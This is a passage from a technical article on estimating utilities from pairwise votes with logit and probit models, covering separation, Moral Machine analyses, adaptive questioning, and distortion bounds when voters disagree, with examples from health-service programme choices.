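It is hard to choose between logit and probit from the votes alone, because the two models make similar predictions. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, logit predicts that A beats C 90 per cent of the time and probit predicts 91 per cent. An analyst would need several thousand answers to tell these two predictions apart, but can fit both models and treat any conclusion that differs between them as unsettled.

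Both models also assume that the noise is equally large for every pair, which is false for some pairs. Almost everyone would choose a programme that saves 401 people over an otherwise identical one that saves 400. With β<sub>1</sub> = 0.52 per hundred people, the logit model predicts that only 50.1 per cent would. Voters make few mistakes because the comparison is easy, so a vote close to 100 per cent doesn't show how much the extra life is worth. The same problem affects the forced choices between kidney patients who differed by one drink a week.

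### What the votes leave undetermined

Adding 100 to every programme's utility doesn't change any choices, because choices depend only on differences in utility. Analysts therefore fix the zero point by convention, such as by setting one alternative's utility to zero or making all the utilities sum to zero. Fang and colleagues point out that when each alternative has its own utility, this works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the alternatives. If voters compare hospitals only with hospitals and vaccines only with vaccines, each group has its own arbitrary zero, and analysts can't tell whether voters prefer the best hospital to the worst vaccine. For the same reason, a feature that always has the same value for both alternatives drops out of the linear model, so its weight can't be estimated.

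The overall size of β is also arbitrary, because it depends on the amount of noise. If the utilities and the noise both double, every voter still makes the same choices. *Nested logit* (2026) works this out for a model in which similar alternatives share some of their noise. That model has several noise scales, but the choice probabilities depend only on the products of scales and weights, so the analyst must still fix exactly one scale by convention.

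The logit and probit columns above differ mostly because of this convention. The standard logit model sets the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison to about 1.81, while the probit model used for the table sets it to 1. Dividing the logit gaps by 1.81 gives 0.61 and 1.21, close to the probit gaps of 0.67 and 1.28. The earlier probit gap of 0.70 between programmes A and B used a third convention, in which each alternative's own noise has a standard deviation of 1.

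This matters when comparing two surveys. Suppose a second group of voters has the same values as the first but answers in a hurry, with twice as much noise. Its fitted weights will be 0.26 and 0.065 instead of 0.52 and 0.13. The weights are smaller because the second group answers less consistently, not because it cares less about saving lives. The ratio of the two weights is 0.25 in both groups, so analysts should compare the ratios.

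The ratio can also be estimated more precisely than either weight. If the 3,000 answers in the example are independent, the standard errors are about 12 per cent of β<sub>1</sub> and 14 per cent of β<sub>2</sub>, but only about 3 per cent of their ratio, because most of the uncertainty is about how noisy the voters are, which affects both weights together. Turning ratios into a scale with a meaningful unit requires anchoring, a separate step that ties the ratios to reference outcomes.

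### Too few answers for too many features

A unanimous vote gives no finite gap, and the same problem can arise less visibly when there are many features. Suppose a voter answers 20 questions, each with only one programme that treats children, and she always chooses it. With a weight of 3 on treating children, the logit model gives each answer a probability of 95 per cent. With a weight of 5 it gives 99.3 per cent, and with 10 almost 100. The likelihood keeps rising with the weight and never reaches a maximum.

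Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when some combination of weights predicts every answer correctly, or predicts some as ties and the rest correctly. Several features together can cause it, even if no single feature decides every choice. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) gives the usual definition, under which the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist if even one weight is infinite. Switching to the probit model doesn't help, because the condition is the same.

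Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out how many features cause separation in large data sets with normally distributed features. If the features have nothing to do with the answers, separation is almost certain with more than one feature for every two answers, and almost never happens with fewer. The limit is lower when the features do influence the answers, because consistent voters are easier to predict perfectly. Chardon and colleagues found that the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features multiplied by the strength of their influence. They also found that features with only two values can behave much worse than normally distributed ones, depending on which weights are large. This could be a problem for surveys, whose features often have only two or three levels.

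Fitting a model to a pooled survey with ten features and thousands of voters is usually safe, but fitting one to a single person's 20 or 40 answers is not, especially if that person is decisive. Large surveys also become risky when the analyst adds combinations of features, because some combinations occur only a few times.

Separation may show up as enormous weights with even larger standard errors, since fitting software can stop at an arbitrary point and report the weights it has reached. Analysts can test for separation with linear programming, a standard method for checking whether a set of inequalities has a solution. Near-separation is harder to notice. According to Chardon and colleagues, the fitted model then tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The relative sizes of the weights may be about right while their overall size is much too large, so the model correctly predicts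 which option is more likely to be chosen but overstates how likely.

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and it guarantees a single finite answer whatever the votes were. It is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that treats each weight as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. For the voter who chose the children's programme 20 times out of 20, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a weight of 2.1 and an 89 per cent predicted probability that she would choose such a programme again. A standard deviation of 3 gives a weight of 3.8 and a probability of 98 per cent.

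Her answers show that the weight is probably large, but its estimated size depends mostly on the analyst's prior. Analysts usually set the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one whose fitted model best predicts answers left out of the fitting. Anyone who publishes the weights should also report how much they change with the penalty.

### Beyond a weighted sum

A linear utility function counts the tenth extra year of life as much as the first, and counts it equally for every patient. An analyst can allow for diminishing returns by replacing years with their logarithm or by giving each number of years its own weight. The analyst can let a year count for more in a child by adding an interaction, a new feature equal to years for a child and 0 for an adult. The analyst can also add a threshold, such as a feature that is 1 if the patient has any dependants and 0 otherwise. The utility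 is still linear in the weights, so the log-likelihood stays concave.

But the analyst has to think of these features, and the number of possible features quickly becomes very large. With a Gaussian process, the analyst doesn't have to list them. The method starts from a prior over whole utility functions, usually one in which similar alternatives have similar utilities, and updates it with the votes. Benavoli points out that it also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, which is greatest for alternatives unlike any that voters have seen. The drawback is computing time, which in the basic method grows with the cube of the number of answers, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Approximations can make the time grow only in proportion to the data.

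A neural network can also learn a utility function of almost any shape from the features, and it can be trained on millions of answers. Its log-likelihood is not generally concave in its weights, so two training runs can produce different weights. The weights also have no direct interpretation.

Making the utility function more flexible doesn't remove the assumption that one exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70 per cent of the vote. No set of utilities can reproduce this cycle. If voters compare all three pairs equally often, the best logit fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts 50 per cent for each pair. If they compare A and B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, only because of how often each pair was compared.

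Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind this example. When the logit form is wrong, fitting it finds the utilities whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, on a standard measure of distance that weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. In their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the logit form was correct and still 6.6 points when it was wrong. An analyst who suspects cycles can instead model each pair's probability directly, but then has no utility function to apply to policy.

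### What a simple utility function missed in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine data are large enough to show which departures from a weighted sum matter. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15.2 million of the Moral Machine decisions, all from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Its baseline was a logit model with 22 weights. Twenty were utilities for the types of character, which the model added up for each group. The other two were penalties, one for having to swerve to save a group and one for a group crossing illegally.

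They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information. The network predicted worse than the simple model on small samples but better on large ones. Its advantage on large samples showed that the simple model was making systematic errors.

The researchers looked for the simple model's errors in dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. They compared it with the network rather than the votes because, in a large data set, the largest differences from the votes are often flukes. For example, over 99 per cent of 649 respondents to one dilemma chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11 to 26 per cent chose to kill the humans.

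The simple model's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas with a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one such dilemma, about 30 per cent of 2,541 respondents chose to kill the human. The network predicted 27 per cent and the simple model 70 per cent. The simple model had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in utility between a person and an animal. Most respondents apparently followed a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the other circumstances.

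Agrawal and colleagues added that rule and five others, such as favouring the young over the old, then added combinations of rules over three more rounds. They tested every model, except the upper bound, on answers they had not used for fitting.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Both (the baseline) | 75.6% |
| Baseline with added rules and combinations | 76.8% |
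| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Upper bound, predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma | 80.4% |

The average improvement in accuracy over the baseline is only 1.2 percentage points, but in one group of dilemmas the baseline picked the wrong side by a wide margin. A car that followed it there would have killed the people whom most respondents wanted to save. Average accuracy is therefore a weak test of a utility function that will be used to decide individual cases.

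The method also revealed effects that the researchers confirmed in new experiments. Participants chose to save criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they chose to save other people over dogs, so the rule about humans and animals seems not to protect criminals fully. Participants also tended to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. A sum of separate utilities and penalties can't represent that difference.

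The first six added rules match the dimensions that the Moral Machine's designers built into the dilemmas, which weakens them as evidence about values. Respondents may have noticed the contrasts and answered accordingly, and they might not apply the same rules to a street with a more ordinary mix of pedestrians.

### Following a voter's decision steps

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, which models how people make decisions in two stages. The voter first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or by reducing the number of dependants to "some" or "none". She then combines the edited features to choose an alternative. The researchers learn the editing rules from her answers, and allow one feature to change how she edits the others. Logit and probit models with linear utility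 are special cases in which she only multiplies each feature by a weight.

The researchers tested the model on decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney, from one study of 15 people and another of 40. The first study described patients by dependants, years of life gained, alcohol consumption and crimes committed. The second used elderly dependants, years of life gained, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. They fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

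The two-stage model predicted 90 per cent of choices correctly in both studies. Ordinary logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum, predicted 90 per cent correctly in the first and 89 per cent in the second. That difference is too small to be a reason to prefer the two-stage model for prediction. A decision tree, which can represent thresholds easily, did worse than either, at 83 and 79 per cent.

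The models differ more in what they imply about the voter than in how accurately they predict choices. In the two-stage model of one participant's choices, a patient's first dependant mattered far more than the second, and extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependants. Logistic regression gave each additional dependant the same weight. The two-stage model predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices and logistic regression 76 per cent, so accuracy alone could hardly show which model described the person better.

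Simulated voters provide a better test because the researchers know the rules these voters follow. The researchers built five, using shortcuts that people had described in interviews. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependants and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, and then added some noise. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds. Across the five simulated voters, it predicted 89 per cent of choices, compared with 85 per cent for logistic regression.

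The choice of form matters most when someone applies the utilities outside the range of the survey. If voters only saw patients with up to two dependants, a threshold and a straight line may fit their choices almost equally well. For a patient with six dependants, the straight line adds six times as much weight as it does for one dependant, while the threshold adds the same weight as it does for one. A health service could guard against this by including some extreme cases in the survey before relying on either curve.

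### Choosing the next question

More answers don't always help, because some questions carry no information about the weights. Suppose one programme saves more people from both death and blindness than the other. A voter who answers without noise will choose the first programme however she weighs life against sight. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik prove in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) that no number of answers can reveal the weights if a survey draws only pairs like this. An analyst could predict every future answer to such questions and still know nothing about how the voter would choose between life and sight.

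The remedy is to choose each question based on the earlier answers. Suppose a voter's w, her weight on a year of blindness averted, is between 0 and 1. The service first asks her to choose between saving 500 people from death and 1,000 from blindness for the same number of years. If she picks the first, w is below 0.5, and the service lowers the 500 to 250 in the next question. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to less than 0.001. If the number of people saved from death were instead drawn at random between 0 and 1,000, it would take about 2,000 answers on average to reach the same precision.

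Ge and colleagues extend the halving method to many features, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the voter's answers are noisy, the method repeats each question and uses the majority answer. This takes many repetitions when two alternatives are nearly tied. In the logit model, a voter facing a utility gap of 0.1 chooses the better alternative 52.5 per cent of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers to distinguish this reliably from an even split. A pooled survey can collect those answers from 1,600 different people instead of one.

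Ge and colleagues also show that random questions are enough when the noise follows the logit model and the features vary sufficiently in every direction. Noise can make an otherwise useless question informative. For example, if two pairs each contain a programme that is better in every respect, and it wins 75 per cent of the vote in one pair but 90 per cent in the other, the difference reveals something about the weights. But that information comes entirely from the assumed shape of the noise, and the assumption is least trustworthy for these pairs, where real voters make few mistakes. Questions that force a trade-off depend less on this assumption.

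Questions can also be too hard or too easy. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the losing alternatives tended to be. At both extremes, some alternatives were poorly connected to the rest by comparisons, and the estimated utilities tended to be less accurate when this happened. Estimates could be inaccurate even when the alternatives were well connected, because those with nearly equal utilities were still hard to rank.

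Adaptive questioning also has drawbacks. A program that invents scenarios may produce ones that make little sense to a voter. It also concentrates on pairs to which the current model assigns nearly equal utilities, so it may never ask the question that would reveal a threshold or interaction missing from the model. As Fang and colleagues note, standard statistical analyses assume that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the utilities, an assumption that adaptive questioning violates by design. A survey can therefore choose some of its questions at random and use the answers to check both the form of the utility function and the precision of its weights.

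## When voters disagree: what the model recovers

A pooled model treats every difference between voters as noise around one set of values. When voters hold different values, the model still returns a single set of scores, and nothing in the output indicates that their values differ. Those scores can rank the alternatives differently from the voters' average utility, no matter how many people vote.

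### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose the health service can build either an ambulance station (A) or a dialysis unit (B). Sixty per cent of voters prefer A by 2 logit units. The other 40 per cent have a relative with kidney disease and prefer B by 6 logit units. Each voter follows the logit model, so a voter in the majority chooses A 88.1 per cent of the time and a voter in the minority 0.2 per cent. A's share of the vote is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.529.

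The pooled model turns A's 52.9% share of choices into a utility gap of ln(0.529/0.471) ≈ 0.12 and ranks A first. But 60% of voters prefer A by 2 logits and 40% prefer B by 6. If a logit unit means the same for every voter, the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which puts B well ahead.

The error comes from the shape of the logit curve, which flattens towards 0 and 1. A voter who prefers B by 6 already chooses it almost every time, so a stronger preference adds very little to B's vote. If the minority preferred B by only 3, A would get 54.7 per cent and the average utilities would be tied. If the minority preferred B by 60, A would still get 52.8 per cent, although average utility would favour B by 22.8. Recruiting more voters would make the estimate of A's share more precise but would not correct the error.

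Disagreement also shrinks the estimated gap between two options when all voters prefer the same one. If half the voters prefer A by 1 and half prefer it by 3, the average is 2, but the pooled model gives 1.67. The weight on a feature that voters value very differently can therefore be too small compared with the weight on a feature they agree about.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Even with only two alternatives, two populations can produce identical vote shares but differ in average utility, unless the curve that links utility gaps to choice probabilities is a straight line.

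### Why the pooled ranking is a Borda count

With three or more alternatives, the pooled logit model ranks them by Borda score, which is an alternative's chance of beating an opponent picked at random. This holds when the model fits a separate score for each alternative, with no features linking the scores, and there are enough votes to estimate accurately how often each alternative beats each other one. The survey must also draw both members of every pair independently from the same distribution over alternatives.

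The proof is short. Let μ(z) be the chance that the survey draws alternative z, and let r(z) be its fitted score. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, and for alternative y that condition works out as

Σ<sub>z</sub> μ(z) P(y beats z) = Σ<sub>z</sub> μ(z) F(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the Borda score the model predicts for y. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every alternative, because all of them are compared with opponents drawn from the same distribution μ. An alternative with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher fitted r(y). Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

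As a result, the pooled ranking of A and B depends on the other options in the survey. Suppose the service adds a hospital car park (C). The majority thinks it is a waste of money and puts it 4 units below the dialysis unit. The minority visits the hospital often and puts it halfway between the other two. A still beats B with 52.9 per cent of the vote. But A beats C with 61.7 per cent, while B beats C with 97.0 per cent. If the three pairs come up equally often, B wins 72 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 57 per cent, so the pooled model now ranks B first.

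That agrees with average utility here, but only by luck. If the survey draws A and B equally often and C makes up less than about 8 per cent of the draws, A returns to first place, even though no voter's preferences have changed. Adding several slightly different car parks to the survey has the same effect as drawing a single car park more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an alternative less weight when it has close neighbours, though someone must then decide which alternatives count as close.

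The equivalence also fails when the analyst ties utility to features, as most models in this field do. With free scores, a pooled fit always ranks one alternative above another if every voter prefers it. But Halpern and colleagues explain a proof that, for some sets of alternatives and voters, a fitted linear utility function ranks a pair in the opposite order from every voter. The same few weights have to account for all the comparisons at once, so the fit may reverse a unanimous preference if doing so improves the fit on pairs that are more numerous or differ more in their features.

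### How much average utility the votes can hide

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad such mistakes can be. They focused on language models because developers train these on comparisons from many users and usually fit one pooled logit model. But much of their analysis applies to any vote over a list of alternatives.

In their model, each voter gives every alternative a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability F(β(u(x) − u(y))), where F is the logit curve. Earlier, β stood for the list of weights in the linear utility function. Here it is a single number, the same for every voter, that measures how reliably choices follow utilities. The easiest possible choice is between an alternative with utility 1 and one with utility 0. If a voter picks the worse one 1 per cent of the time, β is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. If she does so 10 per cent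 of the time, β is ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

The distortion of a result is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility achieved. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that voters get half the average utility they could have had. A method's distortion is the distortion of its result for the worst possible population, with unlimited voters.

Dividing the logit gaps by 6, which sets β to 6, puts the ambulance station and the dialysis unit on this scale. The majority values A at 1/3 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1. A's average is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, so choosing A has a distortion of 2. But the majority might instead value A at 1 and B at 2/3. Every vote would look the same and B would still lead by 0.2, but the distortion would be only 1.33. The ratio depends on where each voter's zero lies, which can't be inferred from comparisons.

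Gölz and colleagues proved that if each voter makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>).

The proof constructs a population whose votes carry no information. For example, suppose that β is 4.6 and that 38 per cent of voters value one special programme at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 62 per cent value the special programme at 0 and all the others at 0.3. The vote between any two programmes then splits evenly, so no method can find the special one except by luck, even though its average utility is 0.38, about twice the 0.19 of each of the others. This ratio rises towards the bound of 2.34 as the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority gets smaller to match.

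The bound is the logit curve's slope at the centre divided by its average slope between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1. The curve is steep in the middle, where weak preferences fall, and flat at the end, which strong preferences reach. If the curve were straight, the two slopes would be equal and the bound would be 1.

The maximal lotteries method reaches this limit. It picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average. The pooled model does worse. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at most the square of the best possible distortion, and that for large β it is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible.

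That left a wide gap between β and roughly β²/4. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, closed most of it by proving that Borda count's distortion is at most twice the best possible. They assume that every voter ranks all the alternatives according to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logit model to whole rankings.

| Error rate on the easiest choice | β | Best possible guarantee | Pooled model, bound from Gölz and colleagues | Pooled model, bound from Alipour and Goyal |
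|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 | 2.75 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 | 6.92 |

The newer bound is tighter when voters' error rate is below about 2 per cent, and the older one is tighter when the rate is higher. Under either bound, the pooled model makes much better use of the votes than some other methods do. Alipour and Goyal found that if the service counts only first choices, the distortion can grow with the number of alternatives or exponentially with β.

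These guarantees fail if the survey does not draw the two members of each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues proved that the pooled model's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. The guarantees don't cover, for instance, a survey that mostly compares new programmes with popular ones, or an adaptive survey that picks pairs by the programmes' current scores.

The guarantees get worse as voters become more reliable because mistakes are the only sign of how strong a preference is. This suggests asking about smaller differences, where voters make more mistakes and the logit curve is almost straight. Suppose the service could offer the choice between the ambulance station and the dialysis unit at a tenth of the scale, and every voter's utility gap shrank in proportion. The majority would then prefer A by 0.2 and the minority would prefer B by 0.6. B would win with 52.8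 per cent of the vote, and the pooled gap of −0.114, multiplied by ten, would give −1.14, close to the true −1.2. But few programmes can be divided like this. The method also relies on the logit model holding for tiny differences, which some voters would probably ignore.

### When one comparison per voter is enough

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. In their model, one comparison per voter is enough to find the alternative with the highest average utility.

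The analysis assumes that each voter's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that every voter's vector of weights, θ, has the same length (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). It also assumes that survey questions can involve any mixture of feature differences, and that these mixtures are drawn evenly from all directions.

If we asked one voter about every possible direction and added up the directions she votes for, the sum would point along her θ. For each of these directions that leans to one side of θ, another leans equally far to the other side, so the sideways parts cancel. The sum has the same length for every voter, because every θ has the same length. Adding up one answer from each of many voters therefore gives a multiple of the average θ. Since utility is linear, the average θ gives the average utility of any alternative.

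A version of the earlier example shows where the information about strength comes from. Suppose the first feature is having the ambulance station instead of the dialysis unit, and the second is shorter waiting times. The majority's weights are 0.33 and 0.94, and the minority's are −1 and 0, so both lists have length 1. These voters make no mistakes. If the survey asks only about the first feature, 60 per cent choose the ambulance station. But the average weight on that feature is 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.2, which favours the dialysis unit. Questions that mix the two features reveal the difference in strength, because the majority will give up the ambulance station for slightly shorter waits, while the minority won't give up the dialysis unit for any reduction in waiting.

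A pooled logit model fitted to evenly spread questions would also recover the direction of the average θ, but its weights would have the wrong overall size. The condition for the best weights again equates two sums of directions, so by the same symmetry the weights point along the average θ. In this setting, then, the choice of questions matters more than the choice between a pooled model and a more elaborate one.

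The result does not extend to inequality. Suppose that in one population, half the voters want money to go to the north and half to the south, while in another, half want to favour the young and half the old. In both, the preferences are equally strong and nobody cares about anything else. Every question then splits the vote evenly in both populations, so a survey with one question per voter can't distinguish them, even though a programme for the north would divide the first and leave the second indifferent.

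Asking each voter two questions reveals the difference, because people in the first population who choose the north once tend to choose it again. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One graded question per voter, such as whether they strongly prefer one option, is also enough for almost any threshold of "strongly".

Estimating a distribution well is much harder than recovering it in principle. The number of voters needed to estimate average utility grows in proportion to the number of features, as does the number needed to estimate the spread of utilities when each voter answers two questions. Finer details of the distribution require far more voters. With two questions per voter, the upper bound on the number needed to estimate the third moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, grows with roughly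 the eleventh power of the number of features.

The two assumptions about weights and questions explain the conflict with the earlier result. Gölz and colleagues put no limits on how a voter's utilities relate to one another, so some voters can care more than others about everything. Their survey also has a fixed list of alternatives, so they can't mix features to find out what a voter would give up.

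Both assumptions are needed. The survey that asked only about the first feature went wrong even though everyone's weights had the same length. When lengths differ, a voter who cares three times as much about everything does not add three times as much to the sum, and a voter who makes no mistakes adds the same amount however much she cares.

A health service partly controls whether the assumption about questions holds, because it writes the scenarios. It can vary features independently and include many trade-offs, although real features such as "child or adult" do not allow every mixture. The assumption of equal length is harder to defend, because it amounts to deciding that everyone's preferences have the same total strength, and survey answers of this kind cannot confirm that.

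### How many repeated answers are enough

Without the linear model, the analyst needs each voter to answer the same comparison several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many times in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. They keep the assumptions of the distortion results, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a logit model with a known β for everyone, and assume fresh noise in each repeated answer.

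The obvious method is to estimate each voter's gap from her own answers and average the estimates. Since no gap can exceed 1, the analyst lowers any estimate above 1 to 1. A voter whose true gap is 1 then sometimes gets an estimate that is too low but never one that is too high. This biases the average, and adding voters doesn't remove the bias. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the analyst wants to detect, the number of times each voter repeats the question must grow in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving Δ requires four times as many repeats.

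Aiyer and Shao found that with a better estimate, the number of repeats needed grows only in proportion to ln(1/Δ), so halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats. They also proved that no method can improve on that rate. One version of the estimate replaces the log-odds of a voter's answers with a difference of harmonic numbers, where H<sub>k</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. A voter who chooses A nine times out of ten gets H<sub>9</sub> − H<sub>1</sub> = 1.83, a little less than her log-odds of 2.20. A voter who chooses A all ten times gets 2.93, whereas her log-odds would be infinite.

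For the ambulance station and the dialysis unit, this estimate averages 0.06 in favour of A when each voter answers once. B first leads at nine answers per voter, and at 20 its lead is 0.23, far short of the true 1.2. The estimate improves slowly because members of the minority choose A only about once in 400 answers, so a few answers can't show how strong their preference is. The logarithmic rule treats β as fixed, and its constant can be large when some preferences are very strong.

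Aiyer and Shao also give a method that randomly varies how many times each voter answers. Most voters answer only a few times, and the analyst gives extra weight to those who answer more often, which corrects the bias on average. The maximum number of answers per voter still has to grow with ln(1/Δ), but the average stays constant however small Δ is.

Real surveys often fall short of even this. The researchers point out that Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' responses, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in early 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Repeated answers also have to be independent, but a person who sees the same question nine times will probably remember what she said. Her nine identical answers would then look like a very strong preference.

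| | Gölz and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Aiyer and Shao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Any values from 0 to 1 | Weighted sum of known features, with weights of equal length | Any values from 0 to 1 |
| Questions | Pairs from a fixed list | All mixtures of features, evenly spread | The same pair, repeated to the same voter |
| Noise | Logit, with one β for all voters | None, or the same curve for all voters | Logit, with one known β for all voters |
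| Answers per voter needed to find the highest average utility | One is not enough | One | A number that grows with ln(1/Δ) |

### Models that let voters differ

Most surveys ask each voter several questions, and analysts have three standard ways to use the answers. All three replace the single list of weights with a distribution of weights across voters.

A latent class model assumes that voters fall into a small number of groups, each with its own weights. The analyst estimates the groups' sizes and weights together, without knowing which group each voter belongs to, and usually picks the number of groups that best predicts answers left out of the fitting.

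Suppose each voter chooses twice between the ambulance station (A) and the dialysis unit (B). About 47 per cent choose A both times, 41 per cent choose B both times and only 13 per cent switch. If all voters were alike, about half would switch, so the low rate of switching shows that they disagree. Three answers per voter are enough in principle to work out the sizes of two groups and the strength of each group's preference.

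The estimate of preference strength is sensitive to a few mistaken answers, however. If 1 per cent of all answers are misclicks, the minority's apparent preference falls from 6 to about 4.4, and B's lead in average utility falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

A mixed logit model assumes that the weights vary smoothly between voters, usually with a normal distribution. The probability of a choice is the logit probability averaged over that distribution, and a computer approximates the average by simulation. This suits populations where most people are near the middle, but it can go badly wrong when they are not. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so for a single pair its mean must favour the option that wins the vote. Fitting the model to the same pairs of answers would give a mean of roughly 0.5 in favour of the ambulance station, with a standard deviation of about 6. The model would describe the amount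 of disagreement well but get the average wrong.

A hierarchical Bayesian model typically uses the same kind of distribution, but it also estimates each voter's own weights by combining her answers with what the analyst has learned about the group. If the group's weights on some feature have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a voter's own answers suggest 3 with a standard error of 2, her estimate is 1.4. If more of her answers also suggested 3, the estimate would move closer to 3. A ridge penalty also pulls estimates, but towards zero instead of towards the group mean.

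Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied this method to the Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They described each character by abstract features such as being young, female or a doctor, and modeled each respondent's weights as draws from a normal distribution for the group, which allowed weights to be correlated. For example, someone who values babies highly probably values pregnant women highly too, so an answer about one improves the estimate for the other.

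The hierarchical model was fitted to samples of 4 to 128 people, drawn from 10,000 who had each completed a session of 13 dilemmas. It learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The comparison models included two pooled models and one that estimated each person's weights separately. The hierarchical model was more accurate than the alternatives, and its accuracy rose with the size of the sample. The separate model's accuracy did not rise, because it can't use one person's answers to learn about another.

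The gain over the pooled models is evidence of stable differences between respondents. A pooled model makes the same prediction for everyone who sees a dilemma, so at best it predicts the majority's choice. But a model can predict each person's choices accurately and still get the strengths of their preferences wrong. Someone who spares the young in every dilemma is easy to predict whether her weight on youth is 6 or 60, and that difference could determine the average.

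Sometimes the analyst knows which groups matter, such as regions or age bands, and can choose a different outcome for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that one comparison per voter then achieves the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, that group's distortion approaches 1.

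They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, choosing coffees from one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility directly from the held-out ratings. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same lottery over coffees. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds for reliable voters, though choices between coffees may be a poor guide to choices between medical treatments. A health service could use the method for local clinics, but not for a national programme that is the same for everyone.

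### Noisy answers and weak preferences

In all these models, noisier answering shrinks a voter's fitted weights just as weaker preferences would, and more answers can't fully separate the two. Comparing two surveys by their ratios of weights avoids this problem, but an average across voters is still affected because it also depends on the size of each voter's weights.

In the running example, the majority chooses the ambulance station 88 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 2 if their answers are as noisy as the minority's. But they may care as much as the minority does and answer with three times as much noise, in which case their gap is 6 on the minority's scale. The average then becomes 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 in favour of the ambulance station, the same size as before but in the opposite direction. The votes are identical in both cases, so a hierarchical or latent class model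 that assumes equal noise would report the first answer without any sign that the second was possible.

To tell a careless voter from a careful one with a weak preference, the analyst can ask a question or two in which one programme is better in every respect. The careless voter makes mistakes even on these, while the careful voter wavers only on close choices. The analyst can also check whether a voter's weights are small on every feature or just on some.

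Response times can also help explain inconsistent answers. Kim and colleagues analysed 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Americans, leaving out any that took over two minutes, and found that respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model gave each choice a probability close to one half. Inconsistent answers therefore suggest a close decision if they were slow and careless clicking if they were fast. Response times also vary with reading speed and interruptions, so they are better for comparing one person's answers with each other than for comparing different people.

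None of these checks can identify a voter who answers carefully but cares less than others about everything. The analyst has to choose a scale for her utilities before including them in an average. The dialysis unit leads by 1.2 if each voter's utilities are measured relative to the noise in her own choices. The ambulance station leads by 60 to 40 if every voter's preference between the two programmes is treated as equally strong.

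## Combining the voters into one utility function

A health service that knew every voter's utilities exactly would still have to combine them. Reasonable rules for combining them can lead to different choices of programme, and collecting more votes does not settle which rule is right.

### One set of utilities, two winners

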